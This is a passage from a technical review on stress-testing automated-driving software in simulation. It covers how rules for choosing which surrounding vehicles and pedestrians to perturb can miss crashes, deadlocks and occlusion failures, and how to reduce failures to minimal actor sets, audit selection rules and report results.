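This objection is only partly right, because C's braking has a probability too. Let p be the probability that C brakes hard, r the probability that A then brakes in response, and u the probability that A brakes hard unprompted. The real chain has probability p × r, and the substitute has probability u. If C has no more reason to brake than A, both p and u might be 0.001. With r = 0.9, the chain's probability is then 0.0009, close to the substitute's, and the substitution does no harm. But if C brakes hard for an upcoming turning in 5% of runs, the chain's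 probability is 0.045, which is 45 times the substitute's.

Perturbing only the nearest car can make a crash in a queue seem rarer than it is. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how reaction delays add up along a queue, so the first driver behind a braking car may stop safely while drivers farther back crash. For example, suppose five cars and then the ego drive at 12 m/s with 10 m gaps, and each starts to brake one second after the vehicle in front. The first car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops in 18 m. Each vehicle behind it travels 12 m before braking but has a gap of only 10 m, so it must stop in 2 m less than the vehicle ahead. The other four cars must brake at 4.5, 5.1, 6.0 and 7.2 m/s². The ego would need 9.0 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² that cars could manage in the reachability example. To reproduce this crash by perturbing the nearest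 car alone, the search must make that car brake at 7.2 m/s² when nothing ahead of it is braking, which is probably much rarer than the first car braking at 4 m/s².

Substitution can also change what the ego detects. An ego that detects C braking might slow down before A does. It would then crash only in the substituted version, so the failure would be a false alarm.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) traces one such chain in simulated traffic where cars broadcast their movements to each other. A stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s². A nearby car responded by moving off, then truthfully reported its own movement. About a second after the false report, a third car received the nearby car's report and accelerated from rest. Editing saved messages would not have produced this result, because the nearby car's reaction had to change the traffic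 while the simulation was running. Hard pruning also breaks a chain if A replays its recorded path, because A then can't react to C. This one example shows that such chains occur, but not how often they end in a crash.

### Actors that matter only together

The crash that needs both A and B is harder to replace. Suppose A brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 39 m ahead of the ego's starting point. The ego reacts after one second and brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 43 m to stop and will hit A unless it changes lanes. If B keeps driving at 15 m/s, it is a car length (5 m) ahead of the ego 1.6 s after the ego starts to brake. The ego can then steer left behind B, clearing A about half a second before they would have collided. If B brakes with the ego, it stays alongside and blocks the lane change, and the ego hits A at about 6 m/s.

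The ego leaves its lane only if A brakes, so B's braking has no effect on its own. A tester who disturbs one actor at a time therefore records two safe runs. Making A brake harder won't expose the failure, since A is already braking as hard as it can.

Still, the run with A alone contains a warning, because the ego could not stop in time and escaped only by swerving. A tester who notices this can disturb whichever vehicle could block the swerve, much as *KG-ASG* fits its supporting vehicles around a main adversary. This works when one vehicle in the pair causes a near miss by itself, but in some pairs neither does.

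Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, found an example in the planners of automated cars. The planner keeps a safety margin around every stationary object and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car. In an invented case, the lane is 3.5 m wide, the ego is 2 m wide and the margin is 0.8 m. One object just outside the lane leaves 2.7 m, so the ego drives on. Adding a second object just outside the other side leaves only 1.9 m, so the ego stops even though the lane is empty.

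Both objects score zero when a tester adds them one at a time, as B and E did in the earlier planner example. Wan and colleagues could detect the planner getting closer to stopping because they measured how near its internal calculations came to that decision. Taking this measurement requires the planner's source code, which many testers don't have.

### Failures without a collision

The ego in this example never touches anything, so a search for collisions alone would not report a failure even if it placed both objects correctly. Wan and colleagues instead searched for violations of common driving norms, such as the norm that a car should keep driving if every stationary object is off the road. They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source automated-driving systems, in eight kinds of driving situations.

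Of the nine flaws they found, seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one case, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that wasn't going to change lanes. F is the equivalent vehicle in the six-actor scene, and its time-to-collision is infinite.

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found failures of this kind among several automated cars. It searches for *deadlocks*, in which each car waits for another and none can move. For example, a car going straight and a car turning left may each stop to let the other pass. The method draws an arrow from each stopped car to any car whose predicted path conflicts with its own, and reports a deadlock if the arrows form a loop. To provoke deadlocks, it adjusts routes and starting times so that the cars reach the same space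 at the same time. Across two driving systems, it found 188.2 deadlocks, compared with 58.8 for the better of two rival methods.

All the cars that could deadlock ran the tested system, so these results are weak evidence about one ego among human drivers. But they show a weakness in criticality measures. Once both cars have stopped, their closing speed is zero and their time-to-collision is infinite, so the deadlock is scored as perfectly safe.

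A tester might reasonably decide to care only about collisions. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research, considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority. They expected deadlocks to become more relevant where many automated vehicles operate together.

That order of priorities is sensible, but unnecessary stops can still be dangerous. Wan and colleagues point out that a car might brake suddenly on a motorway exit ramp, or block a road and force other drivers into the oncoming lane. A search that counts only collisions with the ego would miss a crash between two of those drivers.

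### Actors that hide others

An actor can also help cause a collision without taking part in it. Suppose a van parked beside the road 35 m ahead never enters the ego's path, but hides E from the ego until E steps out from behind it. Hard pruning leaves the van where it is, so the search can still find this crash by perturbing E, but it can't find a crash that needs a van or lorry to hide someone from a different position.

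*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) added a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to recorded traffic, hidden behind existing road users. It ran the same encounters with the vehicles that blocked the ego's view opaque and then transparent, to measure their effect. A separate program tried up to 1,316 manoeuvres to see whether the ego could have avoided the hazard. The table covers encounters in which the program found a safe manoeuvre only if the ego could see the hazard earlier. Each cell gives the collision rate with opaque vehicles, then with transparent ones.

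| Planner | Hidden pedestrian | Hidden cyclist | Hidden vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rules | 100% / 7.2% | 100% / 26.8% | 100% / 3.7% |
| PDM-Closed, which compares several candidate paths | 83.8% / 53.5% | 87.9% / 61.8% | 69.4% / 44.7% |
| LatentDriver, a trained network | 73.9% / 73.9% | 79.2% / 79.2% | 90.3% / 90.3% |

The crash rates with opaque vehicles are high partly because Ma and colleagues chose encounters in which a crash was hard to avoid once the hazard appeared, so the differences between planners are more informative. Making the hiding vehicles transparent prevented nearly all of the simplest planner's crashes with pedestrians but none of LatentDriver's. Ma and colleagues suggest that LatentDriver uses only objects within an 80 m by 20 m area, so it may overlook the hazard even with a clear view. How much a parked van affects the crash rate could therefore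 depend on the planner being tested.

Some crashes are avoidable even when another vehicle initially hides the hazard. In 56 encounters from another set of 515, PDM-Closed crashed only when the vehicles hiding the hazard were opaque. In 35 of those 56, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the hazard appeared. That count may be too high, because the program that searched for safe manoeuvres knew in advance how all the traffic would move.

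There is a little evidence from a real vehicle. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* reports a closed-road test in which an automated car reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position in 11 of 15 runs. The paper reports no runs with the pedestrian in full view, so we don't know how many of the late reactions happened because the pedestrian was hidden.

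### Actors that people consider irrelevant

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks that predict an automated car's path ignore actors that most people would expect a driver to ignore, such as cars in a distant car park.

Five people examined each 20-second recording from part of Waymo's public motion dataset and marked every road user that influenced the car. They were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as *causal* if even one person marked it. Of the causal road users, 24% were marked by only one person. Even so, only 13% of the road users in an average scene were causal.

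The labellers did not have to trace chains of influence. If the ego was behind a queue of five cars, they had to mark only the one directly in front. The first car in the earlier queue example could therefore count as irrelevant, although its braking makes the ego crash.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the non-causal actors and reran three kinds of prediction network: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. Each network proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest of the six. If a network ignored non-causal actors, deleting them would not change its error.

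In most scenes, the error changed by at most 0.1 m, but in some it changed by more than 1 m, and occasionally by up to 8 m. The average absolute change was 0.07 to 0.23 m, depending on the model, or 25% to 38% of the original error. MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes, which partly offset the larger errors elsewhere, so its average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m.

The actors labeled causal did have more influence on the networks. Deleting them changed the error by 0.145 m on average, compared with 0.051 m for an equal number of non-causal actors. But non-causal actors are far more numerous, and deleting all of them changed the error by 0.131 m, so actors with little influence individually can have a substantial influence together.

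Roelofs and colleagues suggest several explanations. A network might use other cars to infer where the road is, even though it receives a map. Or it might perform badly because scenes with so few actors were rare in its training data. If the second explanation is right, the result is less worrying for a failure search, because the search disturbs actors but leaves them in the scene.

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two other networks, MTR and EDA. Deleting the non-causal actors changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while deleting the causal ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. These networks seem less sensitive to non-causal actors than the earlier three, but the comparison is rough because Jost and colleagues trained MTR and EDA on only a fifth of the data.

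In a separate test, the same network, QEANet, was trained five times, and Shapley values were used to find which actors made its predictions more accurate. The five versions agreed on those actors only about as much as chance would predict. A tester who measures actors' relevance on one version of a system may therefore need to measure it again after retraining.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, trained four networks on ordinary scenes. They then took the scenes with the most non-causal actors, removed those actors, and tested the networks on the edited scenes. Average error was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. Part of this increase came from the scenes themselves, because a fifth network that never receives information about other actors also did 6% worse.

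Predicted collisions instead fell by 34% to 39% for three of the four networks and rose by 12% for the fourth. Navarro and colleagues counted a collision when a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another actor's actual path. A large prediction error is not the same as a crash, and no car drove using the predictions in any of these three studies. The planner flaws that Wan and colleagues found are more direct evidence against the premise, because those cars changed their behavior in response to objects that driving norms treat as irrelevant.

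Developers can reduce the problem. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) describes a network that learns which actors are causal and loses less accuracy when the others are removed. However, a tester shouldn't assume the tested system has learned this, since reacting to the wrong actors is one of the faults a failure search might uncover.

### Actors that become relevant later

An actor may become part of a conflict only after the tester has chosen which actors to perturb. Suppose C starts to brake at 4 m/s² at the beginning of the run and stops 88 m ahead of the ego's starting point. A notices late and swerves around C, and is out of the ego's lane after 4.3 s. The ego, still travelling at 15 m/s, is then 23 m behind the stationary C and would hit it in 1.5 s. At the start, C was 70 m away with a time-to-collision of 23.3 s. Ranking by distance puts C fifth out of six, and a reachability check with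 a 3 s horizon excludes it.

Reselecting actors during the run doesn't help here, because C won't look relevant until it starts to brake. The same problem may have kept CARS from switching adversaries more often. Reselection does help when an actor becomes relevant without a disturbance, for instance if A turns off and C becomes the next car ahead.

Whether the ego crashes can depend on how late an actor appears. Ma and colleagues varied the warning time, measured from when a hidden cyclist became visible to when it reached the point of conflict. PDM-Closed's collision rate fell from 59.1% with one second of warning to 5.5% with three. LatentDriver crashed more often with the longer warning. In 29 situations it avoided the cyclist with one second of warning but not with three, apparently because with the shorter warning it had already passed by the time the cyclist arrived. The cyclist also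 had to move faster when the warning was shorter, so timing was not the only difference.

Some scores can account for a hidden actor before the ego detects it. Time-to-collision and reachability can use the simulator's exact positions, including that of a cyclist behind a lorry. Attention weights and measured influence depend on the ego's sensor data, so they can't reflect the cyclist until it becomes visible.

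A score can rank only the actors already in a scene. When Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 recorded scenes unchanged, they found only three suitable conflicts between the ego and a hidden vehicle. By inserting vehicles, they created 13,572. Testers who perturb only recorded actors may therefore miss most failures of this kind, no matter how many they perturb.

### What a larger selection or a longer horizon would recover

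A tester could recover some of these failures by selecting more actors or looking further ahead. The table shows how many actors or how much look-ahead this would take in the six-actor scene. The reachability column assumes that the ego holds its speed and lane.

| Failure | Actors to disturb | Actors selected by distance | Actors selected by time-to-collision, lanes respected | Reachability horizon |
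|---|---|---|---|---|
| C brakes, and the ego hits A or C | C | 5 | 2 | 5.3 s |
| A brakes while B stays alongside | A and B | 3 | 6 | 2.6 s |
| E steps into the road | E | 4 | 6 | 2.7 s |

Ranking by time-to-collision finds C quickly, but B, D, E and F all tie at infinity, so only selecting all six actors guarantees that B and E are included. Ranking by distance requires selecting five actors to cover all three failures. A reachability check requires a 5.3 s horizon to include C, and within that time every other actor could also reach the ego, so the check keeps all six. Over ten steps, five actors have about 9 × 10³⁴ possible sequences, compared with 10¹⁴ for two, so selecting five loses most of the theoretical saving.

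Combining rules takes less computation. The two actors with the shortest time-to-collision are A and C, and a 3 s reachability check keeps A, B and E. Together, these four actors cover all three failures. However, we can tell that this combination works only because we already know the failures, and the search must still perturb A and B in the same run to find the second failure.

Selecting more actors helps little when an actor matters because of a fault inside the tested system. Given the same positions and speeds, one planner may stop for a pair of roadside objects while another drives on. A geometric score ranks those objects the same for both planners. It might include them if they happen to be close to the road, but it can't distinguish them from the harmless objects around them. It also can't single out the following car that stops a lane change or the distant parked cars that alter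 a network's prediction.

Vehicles that hide other actors fall in between. A score based only on geometry could detect whether an actor blocks the ego's line of sight to another actor. It would find the parked van but not show that the van matters to PDM-Closed and not to LatentDriver.

A search that rewards only collisions can miss deadlocks, and selecting more actors won't fix this. The cars in a deadlock are close together and could easily reach each other, so a reachability check would usually select them anyway.

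## Finding out what a selection rule misses

To measure selection recall, a tester needs a list of failures found without the rule, because a rule that guided the search will seem to miss nothing. The tester has to run a separate search that may disturb any actor, work out which actors had to be disturbed to cause each failure, and check whether the rule would have selected them. The CARS paper reports recall against labels, which doesn't measure selection recall.

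### Searching a small scene exhaustively

A small scene allows a complete search if the disturbances are coarse. Suppose each of six actors can make one of four changes of movement, starting at one of three moments. That gives 12 disturbances per actor, 2,160 combinations for all pairs and 34,560 for all groups of three. Adding the 72 single disturbances and one undisturbed run brings the total to 36,793 simulations, which take about two hours at 0.2 s each or 26 days at a minute each.

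Testing single actors first and then progressively larger sets finds the minimal failure sets directly, because the tester has already tried every smaller set. The search is complete only for the disturbances on the list, so it may miss a crash that happens only if B brakes between two of the three moments.

The tester should count each minimal failure set once per scene. If E causes 99 recorded crashes, each at a different moment, and A and B together cause one, a rule that selects only E has a recall of 99% by crashes but 50% by sets.

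Recall is probably higher in a small scene than in a crowd, because a pair chosen at random is {A, B} one time in 15 with six actors but one time in 190 with twenty. Comparing the rule with random selection in the same scenes shows how much of its recall comes from chance.

### Reducing a failure to a minimal set

In larger scenes, the tester has to use an ordinary search, which often disturbs actors that the failure didn't need. *Delta debugging*, a technique from software testing, removes the unnecessary ones. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* defines the procedure, which works like this for disturbed actors:

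1. Split the disturbed actors into two groups. Rerun the scene with only the first group disturbed, then with only the second.
2. If either run reproduces the failure, keep that group and return to step 1.
3. If neither does, split the actors into twice as many groups. Try each group alone, then restore one group at a time to normal behaviour while the others stay disturbed. Whenever the failure recurs, continue with the smaller set.
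4. Stop when restoring any single actor makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a search disturbed all six actors, A to F, and the resulting crash requires disturbing only A and B. If the first split puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other, the procedure can finish in four runs. If the groups are A, C, D and B, E, F, the two necessary actors are separated, and the procedure takes up to 19 runs even if the tester never repeats one.

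In the worst case, the technique takes n² + 3n runs for n actors, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022), which applies it to chip-design software. That is 54 runs for six actors, 460 for twenty and 990 for thirty. Trying every subset would take 64 runs for six actors but more than a million for twenty. At a minute per run, 460 runs take nearly eight hours for one failure. Shin and Pennada (2024) warn in *Towards Simplification of Failure Scenarios for Machine Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that a single detailed simulation can take minutes or hours.

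The procedure also requires the undisturbed scene to be safe. If the ego crashes when every actor behaves normally, that failure can't be used to evaluate the selection rule.

After each run, the tester must decide whether the same failure has occurred. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) delete an obstacle from a simulation, and the car still crashes, but in a different place. They count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) is stricter and also requires the record of the run to match the original cause. The tester can mistake two failures for one if the test is too loose, or may keep unnecessary actors if it is so strict that the slight shift in the crash from restoring them counts as a different failure.

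Some simulators give different results when the same scene runs twice. If a crash recurs in only 80% of identical runs, a single rerun after removing a harmless actor has a 20% chance of making that actor look necessary. Three reruns cut that to 0.8% but can triple the computation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem for a rover that leaves its circuit, though it shortens the rover's route rather than reducing a set of actors.

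Shin and Pennada also object that standard reduction methods rest on two assumptions that may be false for autonomous systems. The first is that a failure persists when more disturbances are added. In our scene, E might step out early and make the ego slow down, which would prevent the crash that A and B would otherwise cause. The second is that only one set of actors can cause the failure.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the second. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on a track are enough to cause a crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Deleting obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but deleting both 1 and 3 does.

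If two sets of actors can cause the same failure in this way, a rule needs to select only one of them. Delta debugging returns one set, so a tester who checks only that set may wrongly record a miss when the rule chose the other. Repeating the reduction with the actors in a different order may reveal the second set. A quicker check is to restore the original behavior of every actor the rule left out and rerun the simulation once. If the failure recurs, the rule selected enough actors. Otherwise, a full reduction can show whether the rule missed any that were needed.

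### Restoring an actor is different from deleting it

A selection rule determines which actors may behave unusually, and every actor stays in the scene. The reduction should therefore return actors to normal behaviour. Deleting them instead tests which actors had to be present, and can make the set too large or too small.

Suppose A brakes hard and the ego hits A because B, driving normally, blocks the left lane. Restoring B to normal driving changes nothing, so the minimal failure set is {A}. If B were deleted instead, the ego could escape into the left lane, which would make B look necessary. A rule that selected only A would then be scored as missing a failure it could have found.

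Suppose B speeds up and leaves a gap. The ego moves left to pass A, but F has also moved left and hits the ego. If the tester restores B, the gap closes and the crash disappears, so B belongs in the set. Deleting B instead leaves both the gap and the crash, so B looks irrelevant.

The tester also has to define "normal" behavior. If restored actors replay recorded paths, a crash that began with C's braking may disappear only because A can't react to C. Using a reactive driver model avoids this problem, but the tester should use a fixed random seed or repeat each run.

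The tester also should not replace an actor's behaviour with the safest possible driving, because an exceptionally careful driver may prevent a crash that a normal driver would not. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses this replacement to assign responsibility, and finds one or two responsible agents in each of three road scenes. In one, an SUV could have avoided a lorry by stopping before it merged onto the highway. *CrashAgent* (2025), which reruns reconstructed accidents with changed behaviour, acknowledges that changing the vehicle that merely responded can also prevent the collision.

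### How many actors a failure needs

The most direct counts come from Elimelech and colleagues, who took 32 crashes of a simulated car controlled by a neural network, eight at each of four levels of crowding, and looked for smaller sets of obstacles that still caused each crash. They tried every subset of the obstacles the car had observed. They also tried a faster method, which estimates each obstacle's importance from 200 random deletions, adds obstacles to an empty track in order of importance until the crash returns, and then looks for a smaller set among those added.

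| Obstacles on the track | Median size of the smallest set | Median runs, every subset | Median runs, faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The sets grow much more slowly than the crowd, which is encouraging for disturbing only a few actors. But a median of 2.5 or 3 among eight crashes means that at least four of the crashes needed three or more obstacles. So on tracks with nine or more obstacles, even a perfect rule limited to selecting two would have had a selection recall of at most one half.

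These obstacles never move, and the researchers deleted them instead of restoring them, so the numbers could be different for moving traffic. A moving car can influence the ego through another car, which might make the sets larger. But one badly driven car can cause a crash by itself, which would make the sets smaller.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, come close to measuring selection recall. For each crash, they found every minimal set of obstacles. They then went down each of two obstacle rankings, recorded the share of these sets that lay entirely within the obstacles considered so far, and averaged that share over the whole ranking. The ranking based on deleting obstacles averaged between 0.08 and 0.41, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. The ranking based on how little the obstacles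 had to move to change the outcome averaged between 0.19 and 0.46.

For comparison, a random order would score about one third if every set contained two obstacles, and about one quarter if every set had three. The second ranking usually beat the first, but neither would reliably put a whole set near the top. The researchers calculated both rankings from 50 or 100 reruns of a crash they had already found, an advantage that a selection rule lacks.

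Tracing a failure to a software fault gives different information. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed 110 simulated accidents of the Apollo driving system and linked 93.64% of them to causes such as wrong trajectory predictions (found 51 times) and unsafe motion planning (67 times). In one accident, Apollo mispredicted one vehicle's path, overtook another at a junction, and hit the first. Only reruns could show whether both vehicles had to behave as they did. The method can still help with reduction, since it cut this recording from 17 s to 4 s, which narrows down when the important behaviour occurred.

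### Random audits

A tester can look for failures that no search has found by sometimes ignoring the selection rule and perturbing a random group of surrounding agents. Reducing known failures can't reveal these undiscovered ones.

Suppose a scene has 20 actors, which form 190 pairs, and 10% of episodes (single simulation runs) disturb a random pair. The chance of disturbing a given pair in any episode is then 0.1 × 1/190, or once in 1,900 episodes on average. The tester needs about 5,700 episodes for a 95% chance of disturbing that pair at least once. Working through a shuffled list of the pairs instead would guarantee that each is tried once within 1,900 episodes.

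Larger groups cover more pairs at once. A random group of five out of 20 agents contains a given pair with probability (5 × 4)/(20 × 19) = 1/19. But larger groups are harder to search because they have far more possible sequences of disturbances.

Disturbing the right pair of agents doesn't always cause the failure. If it does so 30% of the time, a tester who disturbs one pair per episode needs about 6,300 episodes on average to find it. A group of five includes the right pair ten times as often, so testing groups of five is more efficient only if those that include the pair cause the failure more than 3% of the time.

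To put an upper limit on how much a rule misses, the tester needs a series of independent audits. In each audit, the tester draws a scene at random, searches it with a fixed budget and without the rule, reduces any failure found to the actors necessary for it, and checks whether the rule would have selected them. If each audit has probability m of exposing a missed failure, the chance that 300 audits expose none is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when m is about 1%, so 300 audits without a missed failure put m below about 1% with 95% confidence. For n audits without a missed failure, the limit is about 3/n. If one of the 300 audits exposes a missed failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

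This limit applies only to the kinds of scenes the tester sampled and the search effort used. Three hundred audits of ten recorded scenes are far less informative than audits of 300 different scenes. The limit also depends heavily on what each audit disturbs. The table assumes 20 actors, a search that always succeeds when it disturbs the right pair, and at most one missed pair per scene.

| Actors disturbed in each audit | Chance of including the missed pair | Limit on the share of scenes with a missed pair, after 300 clean audits |
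|---|---|---|
| A random pair | 1/190 | None |
| A random group of five | 1/19 | 19% |
| All twenty | 1 | 1% |

With random pairs, 300 clean audits are almost worthless, because even if every scene contained a missed pair, the tester would have a 21% chance of never drawing one. Disturbing all twenty actors gives the tightest limit in theory, but that search is also the least likely to find a failure that exists. If it finds only one in five, the limit rises from 1% to 5%.

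A miss rate of 1% per audit doesn't imply a selection recall of 99%, because recall is measured only over the audits that found failures. If 300 audits found only 15 failures and the rule would have caught all of them, the tester can conclude only that its recall is above about 82%. Showing that recall is above 99% takes about 300 failures with none missed.

### Comparing the remedies

If the tester finds in the audits that the rule missed failures, they can combine several scores, reselect actors during the run, include some random groups of actors, or increase k, the number of actors the rule selects.

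| Remedy | Main cost | Misses it can recover | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several scores | A few more actors to disturb | Actors that one score ranks low and another ranks high | Indirect |
| Reselection during the run | New scores at every step | Actors that become relevant as the traffic moves | Used in complete systems, but not isolated |
| Random mixing | A fixed share of the episodes, such as 10% | Any actor in the scene, but slowly | Proposed; random choice tested as a rival to scoring |
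| Larger k | A bigger search in every episode | Actors just below the cut-off, and some larger groups | Tested on crash rates, not on selection recall |

Combining scores is a good first step because simple scores take little computation. It worked in the six-actor scene, and Mei and colleagues' comparison of rules is indirect evidence that it would help elsewhere. Scores that all rely on present motion may still miss the same actors.

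The compute needed for reselection depends on the score. Recomputing distances takes almost no time, while measuring influence by removing agents takes many planner runs. Feng and colleagues' method and CARS both reselect, but their results don't show how much reselection contributed.

Of the four, only random mixing can reach an actor that every score ranks low. It is slow, so it may be most useful for working out how to change the selection rule. If the missed actors usually rank third or fourth, a larger k will recover them, but if they are scattered throughout the ranking, the tester needs a different score.

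Increasing k makes every episode harder to search, and the experiments with *LLM-attacker* and ScenGE gave conflicting results about the benefit. A tester could compare all four remedies by giving each the same total number of simulations and counting the distinct minimal failure sets it finds.

### What a test report should state

Without knowing how the tester chose the actors, a reader can't tell whether "no failures found" means that the system is safe or that the search never disturbed the right ones. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) gives some of this information. Its adaptive stress tests start with 40 vehicles on a three-lane motorway and control the eight closest to the ego. The ego's software receives the positions and speeds of only the five closest, so a more distant vehicle can affect it only through other traffic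 or by moving closer.

A complete report should state:

- **The rule.** This includes the settings of the score, such as whether time-to-collision respects lanes or what acceleration limits a reachability check assumes, and how often the rule reselects.
- **The value of k**, and the number of actors in the scene.
- **The horizon**, both for the score and for the run, since a 3 s check in a 10 s run can exclude actors that arrive later.
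- **The behaviour of the unselected actors.** The reader needs to know whether the tester used hard or soft pruning, and whether these actors could react to others.
- **The audit result.** The reader needs the number of audits, how the tester drew the scenes, which actors each audit disturbed, the search budget, and how many failures the audits found and the rule would have missed.

For example, a tester might report that 300 audits that disturbed every actor, with 10,000 simulations each, found 40 failures, and that the rule would have missed six of them. The rule would have missed a failure in only 2% of audits, but its selection recall was 34/40, or 85% (95% confidence interval about 70% to 94%). Reporting only the 2% would make the rule look much better than it is.
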